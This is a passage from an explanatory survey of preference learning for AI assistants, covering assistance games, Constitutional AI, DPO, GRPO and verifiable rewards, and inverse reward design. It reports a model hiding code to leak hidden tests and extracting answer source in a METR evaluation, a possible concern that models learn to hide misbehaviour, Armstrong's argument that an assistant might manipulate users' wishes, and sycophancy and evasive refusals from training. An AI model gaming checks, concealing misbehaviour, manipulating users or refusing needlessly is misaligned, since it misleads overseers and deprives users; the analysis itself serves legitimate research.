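| How the user chooses | Robot models her learning correctly | Robot assumes she already knows the best option |
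| --- | --- | --- |
| Usually requests the best option so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats a success and switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Requests options in proportion to their chance of being best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising options that she is unsure about | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The user who switches after every failure does badly alone, but she is the easiest to help because each request shows whether the last option succeeded. Knowing that the user is learning isn't always enough, since the first user lost 2.18 when her robot had trained with the third.

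In a 2026 review of the paper, Chan still considered the theorem worthwhile because people often discover their preferences by trying things. But he thought the setting might be too simple to be interesting, and that the paper would have been much stronger with data from real people. He also noted that the paper gives designers little help with modelling human learning, which is hard to do explicitly.

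A user who knows exactly what she wants can still fail to communicate it if the assistant doesn't realize that she is teaching it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that her actions can have a limited effect on an assistant that models her as acting alone. Suppose someone who wants a copy-edit would start with the typos, while someone who wants a rebuild would be equally likely to start with the typos or the outline. If the assistant is 90% sure that she wants a rebuild and she starts with the typos, the probability it assigns to a copy-edit rises from 10% to only 18%, even if it thinks she never makes mistakes. She may have started there to correct the assistant, but it doesn't consider that possibility because it models her as acting alone.

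### Changing what the user wants

In the formal game θ is fixed, so the assistant can only discover it. Stuart Armstrong argues in *Biased reward-learning in CIRL* that an assistant able to manipulate people could in practice choose what it learns. Suppose the writing assistant would earn 10 for a copy-edit but only 6 for a rebuild, which it does poorly. If it can talk the user out of the rebuild, it may infer that she always wanted "a copy-edit if the assistant persuades me, and a rebuild otherwise". In theory it has only updated its belief about θ, but this interpretation gives it a reason to persuade her, because it would earn more for the copy-edit.

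Her behaviour alone cannot show that this interpretation is wrong because, as Armstrong and Mindermann pointed out, many combinations of goals and biases produce the same actions. Designers could rescale the two goals so that neither was easier to satisfy, but the assistant would first have to recognize that there were two. One commenter suggested adding the user's state of mind to the game as something the assistant can affect but not see. Another considered the problem minor, arguing that no machine can be expected to work out what a confused person wants, but Armstrong considers it fundamental. His argument seems strongest for goals that people form while talking to the assistant, which are common when people ask for advice or help with writing.

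### The same error in RLHF

RLHF's human model, the Bradley–Terry formula, is wrong too. Emmons and colleagues treat RLHF as an assistance game in which the human sees pairs of outputs and can only choose one from each. RLHF and assistance games use their human models at different points, so the same mistake can have different effects.

If designers misjudge how careful people are, the mistake multiplies all the fitted rewards in RLHF by the same number. The ranking of responses stays the same, and developers can adjust the KL penalty to compensate. In an assistance game, the same mistake changes how quickly the assistant becomes confident about what the user wants. Suppose a user twice chooses a lightly edited draft over a rebuilt one. If the assistant assumes that β, which measures her carefulness, is 2, it becomes 98.2% sure that she wants a copy-edit. Her real β is 1, so it should be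 only 88% sure. Now suppose the assistant is about to work unsupervised for a day, and the right version would earn her 10 points while the wrong one would lose her 40. It expects to earn 9.1 points by starting right away and 9 by asking first, so it starts without asking. Starting right away actually earns 4.0 points on average.

Systematic errors are a more serious problem for RLHF, because a bias such as a preference for longer answers becomes part of the reward and affects every user. An assistance game whose reward is the true goal would not reward the extra length. However, it could still misinterpret a real user who behaves differently from the simulated ones, as happened with the planner in *Overcooked*.

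Developers can retrain either kind of system on new feedback. Until they do, an assistant trained in an assistance game will interpret users' objections using the same faulty model of the human that caused the mistake.

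## AI feedback and direct preference optimization, from 2022

RLHF was expensive because people had to compare tens of thousands of responses and a reinforcement-learning algorithm had to generate and score new ones throughout training. In December 2022, Anthropic published a method for having a language model do much of the comparing. In May 2023, a group at Stanford showed how to train without the reinforcement learning. Both changes seem to move further away from assistance games, since the first reduces people's role in training and the second removes the estimate of what they want.

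### Principles instead of raters

Anthropic's first RLHF assistants had learned from crowdworkers' choices that flatly refusing a sensitive request was safe. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted a model that would explain its objections instead, and they wanted people to be able to read the aims of training. They wrote those aims as a short list of principles because nobody can summarize tens of thousands of labels. A developer can also rewrite a principle without paying for new labels.

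They started with a model that RLHF had trained only to be helpful, so it went along with most harmful requests. The first stage of their method has four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt designed to provoke harm, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.
2. An instruction asks it to criticize its own answer in the light of a principle, drawn at random from a list of 16.
3. The model rewrites the answer to deal with the criticism. In the wifi example, it now advises against the idea because it would invade the neighbour's privacy.
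4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until there are four revisions.

Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the first revision almost always removed most of the harmful content. Large models did about as well when they rewrote their answers without criticizing them first.

The second stage, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), is RLHF with a language model as the rater. The fine-tuned model generates two responses to each harmful prompt, and another language model, the feedback model, picks the one that better fits a randomly chosen principle. These choices are used to train a reward model, and reinforcement learning then proceeds as usual.

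Bai and colleagues generated 182,831 harmlessness comparisons this way, without any human labels for harm. People still supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons and wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

The feedback model labels each pair of responses with the probability that response A is better. If that probability is 70%, the Bradley–Terry formula converts it to a reward gap of log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. A label of 100% would push the gap up without limit, and all-or-nothing labels gave much worse results than probabilities. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually ended up almost certain, and the policies trained on its choices gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by clamping its probabilities between 40% and 60%, which limits the gap to 0.41.

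### How AI feedback compared with human feedback

Crowdworkers compared the methods by talking with two models at once and picking the better answer to each message. Among models with 52 billion parameters, they judged those trained with AI feedback less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than those trained on human labels for harm. The models trained with AI feedback were also almost never evasive.

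The test somewhat favoured the new method, because crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, while the human-feedback model had learned from older labels that rewarded evasiveness. Some of the improvement therefore came from a better description of what Anthropic wanted, and the experiment can't show that the AI was a better judge than people working from the same description. Still, written principles had a practical advantage, because correcting the old labels would have meant hiring the crowdworkers again.

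AI feedback didn't prevent overoptimization either. Models trained for too long became harsh with users who sent harmful prompts, or told most of them "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

### Written principles in 2026

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026), whereas most of the 2022 principles would each fit in a sentence or two. Willison also reports that, before it was published, a user had persuaded Claude Opus 4.5 to recite the document, which was not in the instructions the model receives at the start of a conversation. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of the model's training.

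Anthropic says it uses the constitution at several stages of training. Claude writes conversations where the constitution might be relevant, responses that follow it, and material that helps later models learn it. Claude also ranks possible responses, as the feedback model did in 2022. This is evidence that written principles have become more important, but not that they have replaced human raters, because Anthropic gives no figures for how much human feedback it still uses.

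Under the constitution, Claude is meant to put human oversight ahead even of its other ethical principles, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. The robot in the off-switch game uses its own uncertainty to work out a similar reason to defer, while Claude receives both the argument and the conclusion as text.

### Deriving direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the comparisons but trained the policy on them directly. Their derivation starts from the standard RLHF objective. For a prompt x, the policy π should maximize

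E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) ]

where the average is over the responses y that π writes. Now define

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The sum in Z(x) runs over every possible response, so dividing by it makes the probabilities in π\* add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the second equation and rearranging gives the reward in terms of π\*:

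r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

If we substitute this for r in the objective, the two π_ref terms cancel and leave

β log Z(x) − β E[ log( π(y | x) / π\*(y | x) ) ]

The first term doesn't depend on π. The average in the second is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*, the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled.

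The equation for the reward is what makes the method possible, because it converts a policy into the reward function for which that policy is optimal. The obstacle is Z(x). With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, the sum has about 10⁴⁷⁰ terms. But the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) is the same for both:

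r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log( π\*(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β log( π\*(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) )

The probability that a rater prefers y₁ is σ of this difference, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). To train a policy π, Rafailov and colleagues put it in the place of π\* and minimize the usual error for a reward model. If the rater preferred y_w to y_l, the loss is

L = −log σ( β log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) )

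In direct preference optimization, the policy acts as its own reward model, with β log(π/π_ref) as the reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this form can represent every reward function the Bradley–Terry model allows, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant affects neither the predicted choices nor the best policy.

### One comparison with numbers

Suppose again that the reference model answers "fix my report" with a light edit 80% of the time and a rebuild 20%. A rater prefers the rebuild, and β is 1. The table shows the loss as the policy changes.

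| Probability of a rebuild | Reward gap | Predicted chance that the rater prefers the rebuild | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% (at the start) | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.98 | 73% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 1.79 | 86% | 0.15 |

For the second row, the gap is log(0.4/0.2) − log(0.6/0.8) = 0.69 + 0.29 = 0.98.

Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely. The update is weighted by the probability that the policy currently gives to the wrong choice, which is 50% at the start and 27% in the second row. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model's text could degenerate.

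Other raters' choices determine where training stops. If 73% of them prefer the rebuild, the average loss is lowest when the policy writes a rebuild 40% of the time. RLHF produces the same policy when its reward model scores the rebuild 1 point higher than the light edit and β is 1. If every rater prefers the rebuild, the loss keeps falling as the probability of a light edit approaches zero.

### What developers gained

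With DPO, developers don't have to train a reward model or the extra network that PPO uses to predict future rewards. They also don't have to generate new responses from the policy during training, a slow step because the policy produces them one token at a time.

In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO despite being simpler. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries of Reddit posts above human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. When people compared the two methods' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time.

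PPO may have done badly partly because it is hard to tune. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a 34-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using test results as the reward. A basic version of PPO cut the model's success rate on introductory problems from 38.6% to 18.0%, but PPO with much larger batches and two other adjustments raised it to 44.4%. On a dialogue task, GPT-4 preferred the tuned PPO model's answers in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. A small team might therefore have been better off with DPO, even if a laboratory with experienced engineers could get better results from PPO.

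Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, ran a more controlled comparison. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. The PPO models scored 0.7 points higher on average. They did better on coding (+2.9), safety (+2.3) and reasoning (+1.3), but worse on truthfulness (−2.5).

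The choice of data mattered much more than the choice between DPO and PPO. The model's average score was 56.8 before preference training and between 51.5 and 61.0 after DPO, depending on which of 14 datasets was used. The best dataset was synthetic, with separate ratings for different qualities of each response. Training on the best human-labelled dataset gave a score of 58.1, although that dataset was 2.6 times as large. A developer in 2024 could therefore gain more by switching from human to AI feedback than by switching from DPO to PPO.

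### What they lost

For each prompt, the DPO loss depends only on how the probabilities of two responses change relative to each other. In the example, those two responses shared all the probability, but a real model can write many others. Suppose training lowers the probability of a rebuild, the preferred response, from 20% to 10% and that of a light edit from 80% to 4%. The reward gap is now log(0.5) − log(0.05) = 2.3 and the loss is only 0.10, lower than in any row of the table, even though the preferred response has become half as likely. The other 86% of the probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

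*Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, describes a variant of DPO that adds a penalty when the preferred response becomes less likely. In a small simulation by Xu and colleagues, ordinary DPO raised the probability of one response that was not in the comparisons from 11% to 23%. PPO is less prone to this because it samples such responses during training and applies the KL penalty to them.

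DPO is also sensitive to comparisons between responses that its own model would rarely write. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues found that 55.4% of a DPO model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% for PPO. They then fine-tuned the starting model on safe responses and ran DPO in rounds, using a reward model to label new responses each time. This raised the share of safe responses to 99.9%, but the responses were much less helpful than PPO's, and the method needed the reward model and sampling that DPO was supposed to remove. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) treats such online versions of DPO as a middle ground between DPO and full reinforcement learning.

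It isn't obvious why fresh samples should help, because a reward model can only lose information from the comparisons and sampling from the policy can't add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues make this point in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025). They proved that the two approaches give the same result if training is perfect and the reward model can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy. They suggest that the two-stage method wins in practice because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. The reward model learns the simple part from the data, and reinforcement learning then has to consider only policies that do well by a simple standard. Swamy and colleagues call this the explanation with the least evidence against it. Leike and colleagues based the separation of reward model and policy on a similar assumption in 2018.

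### Where DPO fits in recent training

Open reports from 2025 and 2026 often place DPO between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *Thomson* (2026) uses it this way because it teaches habits such as output formats with fewer resources than reinforcement learning does. The Bielik team tried PPO with a Polish reward model and got no improvement over DPO. But *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a problem with using DPO on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. DPO made the model less accurate until the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly between those parts.

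Many of the "preferences" in this training no longer come from people. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers use DPO mainly to make their model more capable. They pair a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model and treat the strong model's response as preferred. They argue that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either.

This can have unintended side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examined a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model whose DPO data contained 125,000 strong-and-weak pairs, 125,000 pairs judged by a GPT model and 10,000 multi-turn pairs. The model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through later training, so removing human raters doesn't reliably remove sycophancy. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs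 produced less sycophancy than training only on the strong-and-weak pairs.

DPO can also use AI feedback. To train an agent for long research tasks, *OffSeeker* (2026) used a language model to score several complete attempts at each task. It paired the two best attempts with the two worst and trained on about 21,000 such pairs, which avoided the expense of running the agent throughout training.

### Further from assistance, or closer?

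Like assistance-game training, DPO produces a policy without a separate stage for fitting a reward model. But a DPO policy learns from comparisons that raters completed before it interacts with the user, and the loss doesn't reward it for finding out what the user wants.

But that is equally true of RLHF, which uses the same data and the same human model. The only other thing DPO removes is the separate reward estimate. In ordinary RLHF this was already a single best guess, so DPO did not discard any information about uncertainty, but it does make such information harder to add. An RLHF developer can train several reward models before training the policy, and distrust the scores on which they disagree. With DPO, she can still calculate the reward from the policy and the reference model, and test it on new comparisons. However, each extra estimate requires training another full policy, and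 by the time she can compare two estimates, each policy has already been optimized for its own.

DPO is also badly suited to conversations in which the user's replies matter, because its derivation assumes that the policy writes the whole response. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user wants her report copy-edited or rebuilt, and then does what she asks. It earns a reward of 10 for a copy-edit and 6 for a rebuild, which it does less well. If a developer pairs these two conversations, the copy-edit conversation will be the preferred one. The rewards differ because the user gave different answers, but the DPO loss treats the difference as a result of the assistant's choices. Training would therefore make the assistant less likely to rebuild a report when the user asks for that, although it did the right thing in both conversations.

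AI feedback involves people in training even less than DPO does. A person states some principles at the start, and a language model answers the thousands of questions she would otherwise have answered. If she failed to anticipate a case, the feedback model decides it by interpreting the principles. The principles are also the same for everyone, so they contain nothing about what a particular user wants today.

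AI feedback did, though, make assistance games more practical. Laboratories had preferred stored comparisons largely because people couldn't take part in millions of training episodes, but a language model can judge that many. Bai and colleagues already expected AI feedback to automate the regular updates that Anthropic had relied on crowdworkers for.

In the kind of training Laidlaw and colleagues suggest, such a judge would check the result against a simulated user's hidden goal. The designers would still need a model to simulate the user and an algorithm that can learn from whole conversations. But the judge's task might well be easier than in Constitutional AI, because "she wanted only the typos corrected" leaves less to interpret than "choose the less harmful response".

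## Verifiable rewards, from 2024

For some tasks, a program can score a response without a rater or a language model. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Developers have made heavy use of such scores, called verifiable rewards, since 2024. Unlike a reward model, which estimates what people want, the program applies a standard that the developer set before training began.

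### Learning from a group of answers

Training against a checker usually repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question.
2. The checker scores each answer, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

The best-known algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, developed from PPO. If the G answers in a group score r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

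Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and each score is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Other groups of four give different weights.

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
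| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

A rare success therefore gets a larger advantage than a common one. If all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026).) One reason to use large groups is that they make identical scores less likely. If the policy has a 5% chance of solving a problem, four attempts all fail 81% of the time. With 64 attempts, the number Shao and colleagues used, that falls to 4%.

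The algorithm then maximizes the average over the group of

min( ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aᵢ )

minus a KL penalty. Here ρᵢ is the probability of answer i under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, there is nothing to gain from making the answer more than 20% likelier in one round.

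The group's average replaces the extra network that PPO uses to predict future rewards, which is usually about as large as the policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this removes one of the three networks that PPO has to keep in memory. The training signal is cruder, however. In the basic version, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if the policy makes two mistakes that cancel out, training reinforces both.

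GRPO doesn't need a checker. Shao and colleagues used it with a learned reward model and raised their 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### Tülu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). They kept the standard RLHF objective, including the KL penalty, but replaced the reward model with a checker. A correct response received a reward of 10, and any other response received 0. They used PPO to train models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

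The 29,946 prompts were half math problems and half instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on grade-school math problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. Its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8, and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The largest model, with 405 billion parameters, gained more on MATH, rising from 59.9% to 67.3%.

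Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a reward model's scores to the checker's, but the results were noisier and worse than with the checker alone. The checker, though exact, measured only arithmetic and didn't prevent overoptimization. When they weakened the KL penalty, which let the policy move further from its starting point, the policy's average score across the benchmarks usually fell.

### DeepSeek-R1

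These modest gains came from a short final stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported an experiment in which a checker supplied nearly all the training signal after pretraining. DeepSeek took a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, skipped supervised fine-tuning, and trained it with GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct result and one for putting the reasoning between the right markers.

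During training, the resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without having been shown how. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. At one minute per answer, a human rater would have needed about 89,000 hours, and some answers were tens of thousands of tokens long.

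The model's ability came only partly from training with the checker. DeepSeek's developers stress that the pretrained model already had much of the potential. They also found that its training text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so it may have learned indirectly from those models.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them in long training runs, and retraining them would have taken more computing power. Using a rule-based checker also let DeepSeek relax the KL penalty. It set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed changes to the policy without tying the policy to its starting point. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which also uses a rule-based checker, omits the penalty.

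R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, since neither problem lowered its score. For the released model, R1, the developers added a reward for the share of words in the right language. This reward made the model slightly less accurate, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning.

They also brought back preference reward models for general requests. They trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses in which another DeepSeek model had found a clear winner. They trained a second to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, using 106,000 labelled examples. In the final reinforcement-learning stage, they used the rewards from these models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with them led the policy to exploit them.

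That final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The ArenaHard gain may overstate the improvement, because the model that judged the training pairs used ArenaHard's prompt format. Still, the preference rewards did a lot to improve general helpfulness, which the checker had done little to improve.

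### Tasks without an answer key

No program can check whether an assistant has made a muddled report clear. DeepSeek's developers say it is hard to build a dependable reward for tasks such as writing, and they relied on human-written examples and short reinforcement-learning runs for these tasks.

A rubric is a compromise between a checker and a reward model. It lists what a good response to a particular prompt must do, and a language model marks the response against each item. For "fix my report", a rubric might give 4 points for leaving every figure unchanged, 3 for correcting the typos and 3 for keeping the user's structure. A response that corrects the typos and keeps the figures but reorganizes the report would score 7 out of 10. Unlike a constitution, a rubric can be written for a single request. But somebody has to decide that this user wants her structure kept, and the policy can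 still exploit the language model's marking mistakes.

R1's training recipe dates from January 2025, so it is weak evidence of how labs divide their effort among checkers, rubrics and human preferences in 2026.

### An assistance game with nothing to find out

In the terms of an assistance game, a checker fixes θ at one value, which the training process knows. Nothing the user does can change the belief about θ, so information about her wishes is useless, and the game reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. The policy doesn't see the answer key, so it can be uncertain about the answer, but not about θ. If the question determines the answer, the policy has to work it out, and asking the user what she wants wouldn't help.

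For some tasks this is the right model. A formal proof is valid or it isn't, whoever asked for it, and a machine that kept an open mind about whether she wanted a valid one would only waste her time. (She may also want a proof she can follow, which the proof checker doesn't measure.)

In much of programming, the hard part is writing a checker that tests for everything the user wants. Suppose a user asks for a script that adds up the expenses in her spreadsheets, and the checker runs it on three examples. A script that adds up the numbers passes, but so does one that recognizes the three files and prints stored totals, and GRPO gives both the same advantage. The user also wanted the script to work on next month's spreadsheet, but the reward doesn't measure that.

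Now suppose she didn't say whether to include tax, and the tests include it. A policy that asks her gets 0, because a question doesn't pass any tests, while a policy that guesses gets 1 whenever its guess matches the developer's assumption. Training teaches it to guess, even if half of all users want tax left out. There is still uncertainty about θ, but the developer chose one answer when writing the tests, and the policy can't change that choice. If the policy could question a simulated user before the tests ran, the same tests would serve as the hidden goal of an assistance game, as Laidlaw and colleagues propose.

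### Satisfying the checker

A policy optimized hard for a high score may pass in ways the developer didn't foresee. Wen and colleagues had already seen a small model learn to write tangled, incorrect code that passed easy tests. Lambert and colleagues also report overoptimization on their prompts with checkable constraints. More capable models can attack the checker itself.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, a new OpenAI model. METR tries to estimate a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted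 hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
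| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The estimates differ by a factor of more than 20 because the model cheated on several of the long tasks that carry the most information. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data on these tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

OpenAI also acknowledges in its documentation that the model sometimes cheats, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. But neither source shows that training against checkers caused the cheating. METR thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, and it didn't compare models trained with different rewards. The finding is strong evidence that a capable model can seek a high score without doing the task as intended, but weaker evidence about how it came to do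 so.

If developers penalize the cheating they detect, a policy can learn to evade the detector, as it can any other checker. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, since this suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse tendencies. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because it might have learned to hide misbehavior.

### Reading a reward as evidence

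Hadfield-Menell's group had proposed a different response to faulty rewards one year after the CIRL paper. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function that a designer writes as evidence about the one she has in mind. It assumes that she tested the function in some training environment and was likely to choose one that led to good behaviour there.

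Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for each feature of the environment and w the weights she really has in mind. A robot that follows w̃ in the training environment encounters each feature in certain amounts, φ̃. If she is noisily rational, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β w·φ̃). Bayes' rule then gives

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the reward functions she could have written.

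Suppose Alice is designing a robot that drives to a target, and in her training map it can cross four squares of grass or make a detour of two steps. Each step loses 1 point. She can write a reward function that penalizes grass, so that the robot takes the detour, or one that ignores grass. If she really minds grass at 1 point per square, the detour loses 2 points and the grass 4. With β = 1, she penalizes grass with probability

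e⁻² / (e⁻² + e⁻⁴) = 0.88

If she doesn't mind grass, the detour loses 2 and the direct route loses nothing, so the same formula gives 0.12. If she was equally likely at first to mind grass or not, a written penalty for grass raises the probability that she minds it from 50% to 88%.

Now the robot meets lava, which the training map didn't contain. The robot would have behaved the same way in training whatever the value of lava, so every possible value makes Alice's written reward equally likely. Its belief about lava therefore doesn't change, and it can tell that the written reward gives no information about lava. A robot that takes the written reward literally would assume it may cross lava because the reward includes no penalty for it.

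Uncertainty alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing one square of it saves 2 points of driving, and the robot thinks the square is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10. Crossing is then worth −8, 2 or 12, an average of 2, so a robot that maximizes expected reward crosses. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst of the plausible reward functions, which makes it avoid the lava. They acknowledge that it would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. If the robot could ask Alice about the square first, it would cross only when that gained points, for an average of (0 + 2 + 12)/3 = 4.67 before any penalty for asking.

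In their experiments on simulated grids, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the reward literally, even when it had no lava sensor and only 50 raw measurements of each square. Another experiment is closer to the case of a test suite. Two sensors always agreed in training, but on the new map some squares looked like the target to only one of them. The literal robot went to those squares, while the other went to a target that both sensors recognized. Passing the tests and doing the task are likewise two signals that agree on the programs a developer has in mind but differ when a program reads the answer key.

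### Could it work for language models?

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) extended the method by asking the designer to choose between reward functions, with each question selected for how much the answer would reveal. This did substantially better than the original in new environments and could infer complicated rewards from questions about simple ones. But it is unclear whether anyone has applied either version to a large language model.

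The 2017 method would be hard to apply to a language model because it solves a planning problem for each reward function it considers, which would mean training a policy each time. The final reinforcement-learning run for the smallest Tülu 3 model took 65 hours on eight GPUs, so training on 100 alternative rewards would occupy the same GPUs for about nine months. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features, which are unlikely to capture what a user wants from a program.

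A developer could use the worst-case rule without the rest of the method. GRPO takes each score as given, but the developer can run several imperfect checks and use the lowest result as the score. Suppose the four answers that scored 1, 0, 0 and 1 also go through a second check, which finds that the last one copied the expected output. The scores become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The honest answer's advantage rises from 1 to 1.73, and the copied answer's falls from 1 to −0.58. This works only if at least one check catches the cheating, whereas the robot in the lava experiment could avoid lava that nobody had anticipated.

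## Clarifying questions and preference inference in deployed assistants

Raters who compare single replies may prefer a finished piece of work to a clarifying question, because the question only helps a turn later. A model trained on their choices then learns to guess what users want instead of asking.

### Why single-turn comparisons discourage questions

Suppose 60% of the people who type "fix my report" want a copy-edit and 40% want a rebuild. With the same rewards as before, a copy-edit earns an average reward of 6, and asking first earns 9. But if each rater has one of these readings in mind, the copy-edit beats asking first in 60% of comparisons.

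The Bradley–Terry formula converts this to a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the copy-edit. If reinforcement learning then uses a KL coefficient of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a copy-edit by exp(4.05), or about 58. If the reference model asks half the time, the trained policy asks only 1.7% of the time, and the average value falls from 7.5 to 6.05.

Showing raters the next turn doesn't fix this by itself. Suppose each rater answers the question and then sees the version she asked for. Those who wanted a copy-edit still prefer to get it without the question, so the vote is still 60 to 40 for the copy-edit. To get the right label, someone has to count how often each reply leads to the version the rater wanted, which is 60% of the time for the copy-edit and 100% for the question.

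### Labels from later turns

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, based their labels on a count of this kind. They give the example of a question about football, which GPT-4 and Gemini each answered by assuming one meaning of the word. They suspected that single-turn labels caused this.

Zhang and colleagues used factual questions that different people had answered differently, and simulated one user for each answer. When the model asked a clarifying question, every simulated user replied, and the model then answered each of them. The researchers marked as preferred the response that gave the most users the answer they expected, and chose the direct answer in a tie. They then trained the model on these preferences with DPO.

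The table shows results for Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The scores, out of 100, measure how well the model's answers matched those the users expected.

| Model | Clear questions | Ambiguous questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always answers directly | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, trained on example questions only | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
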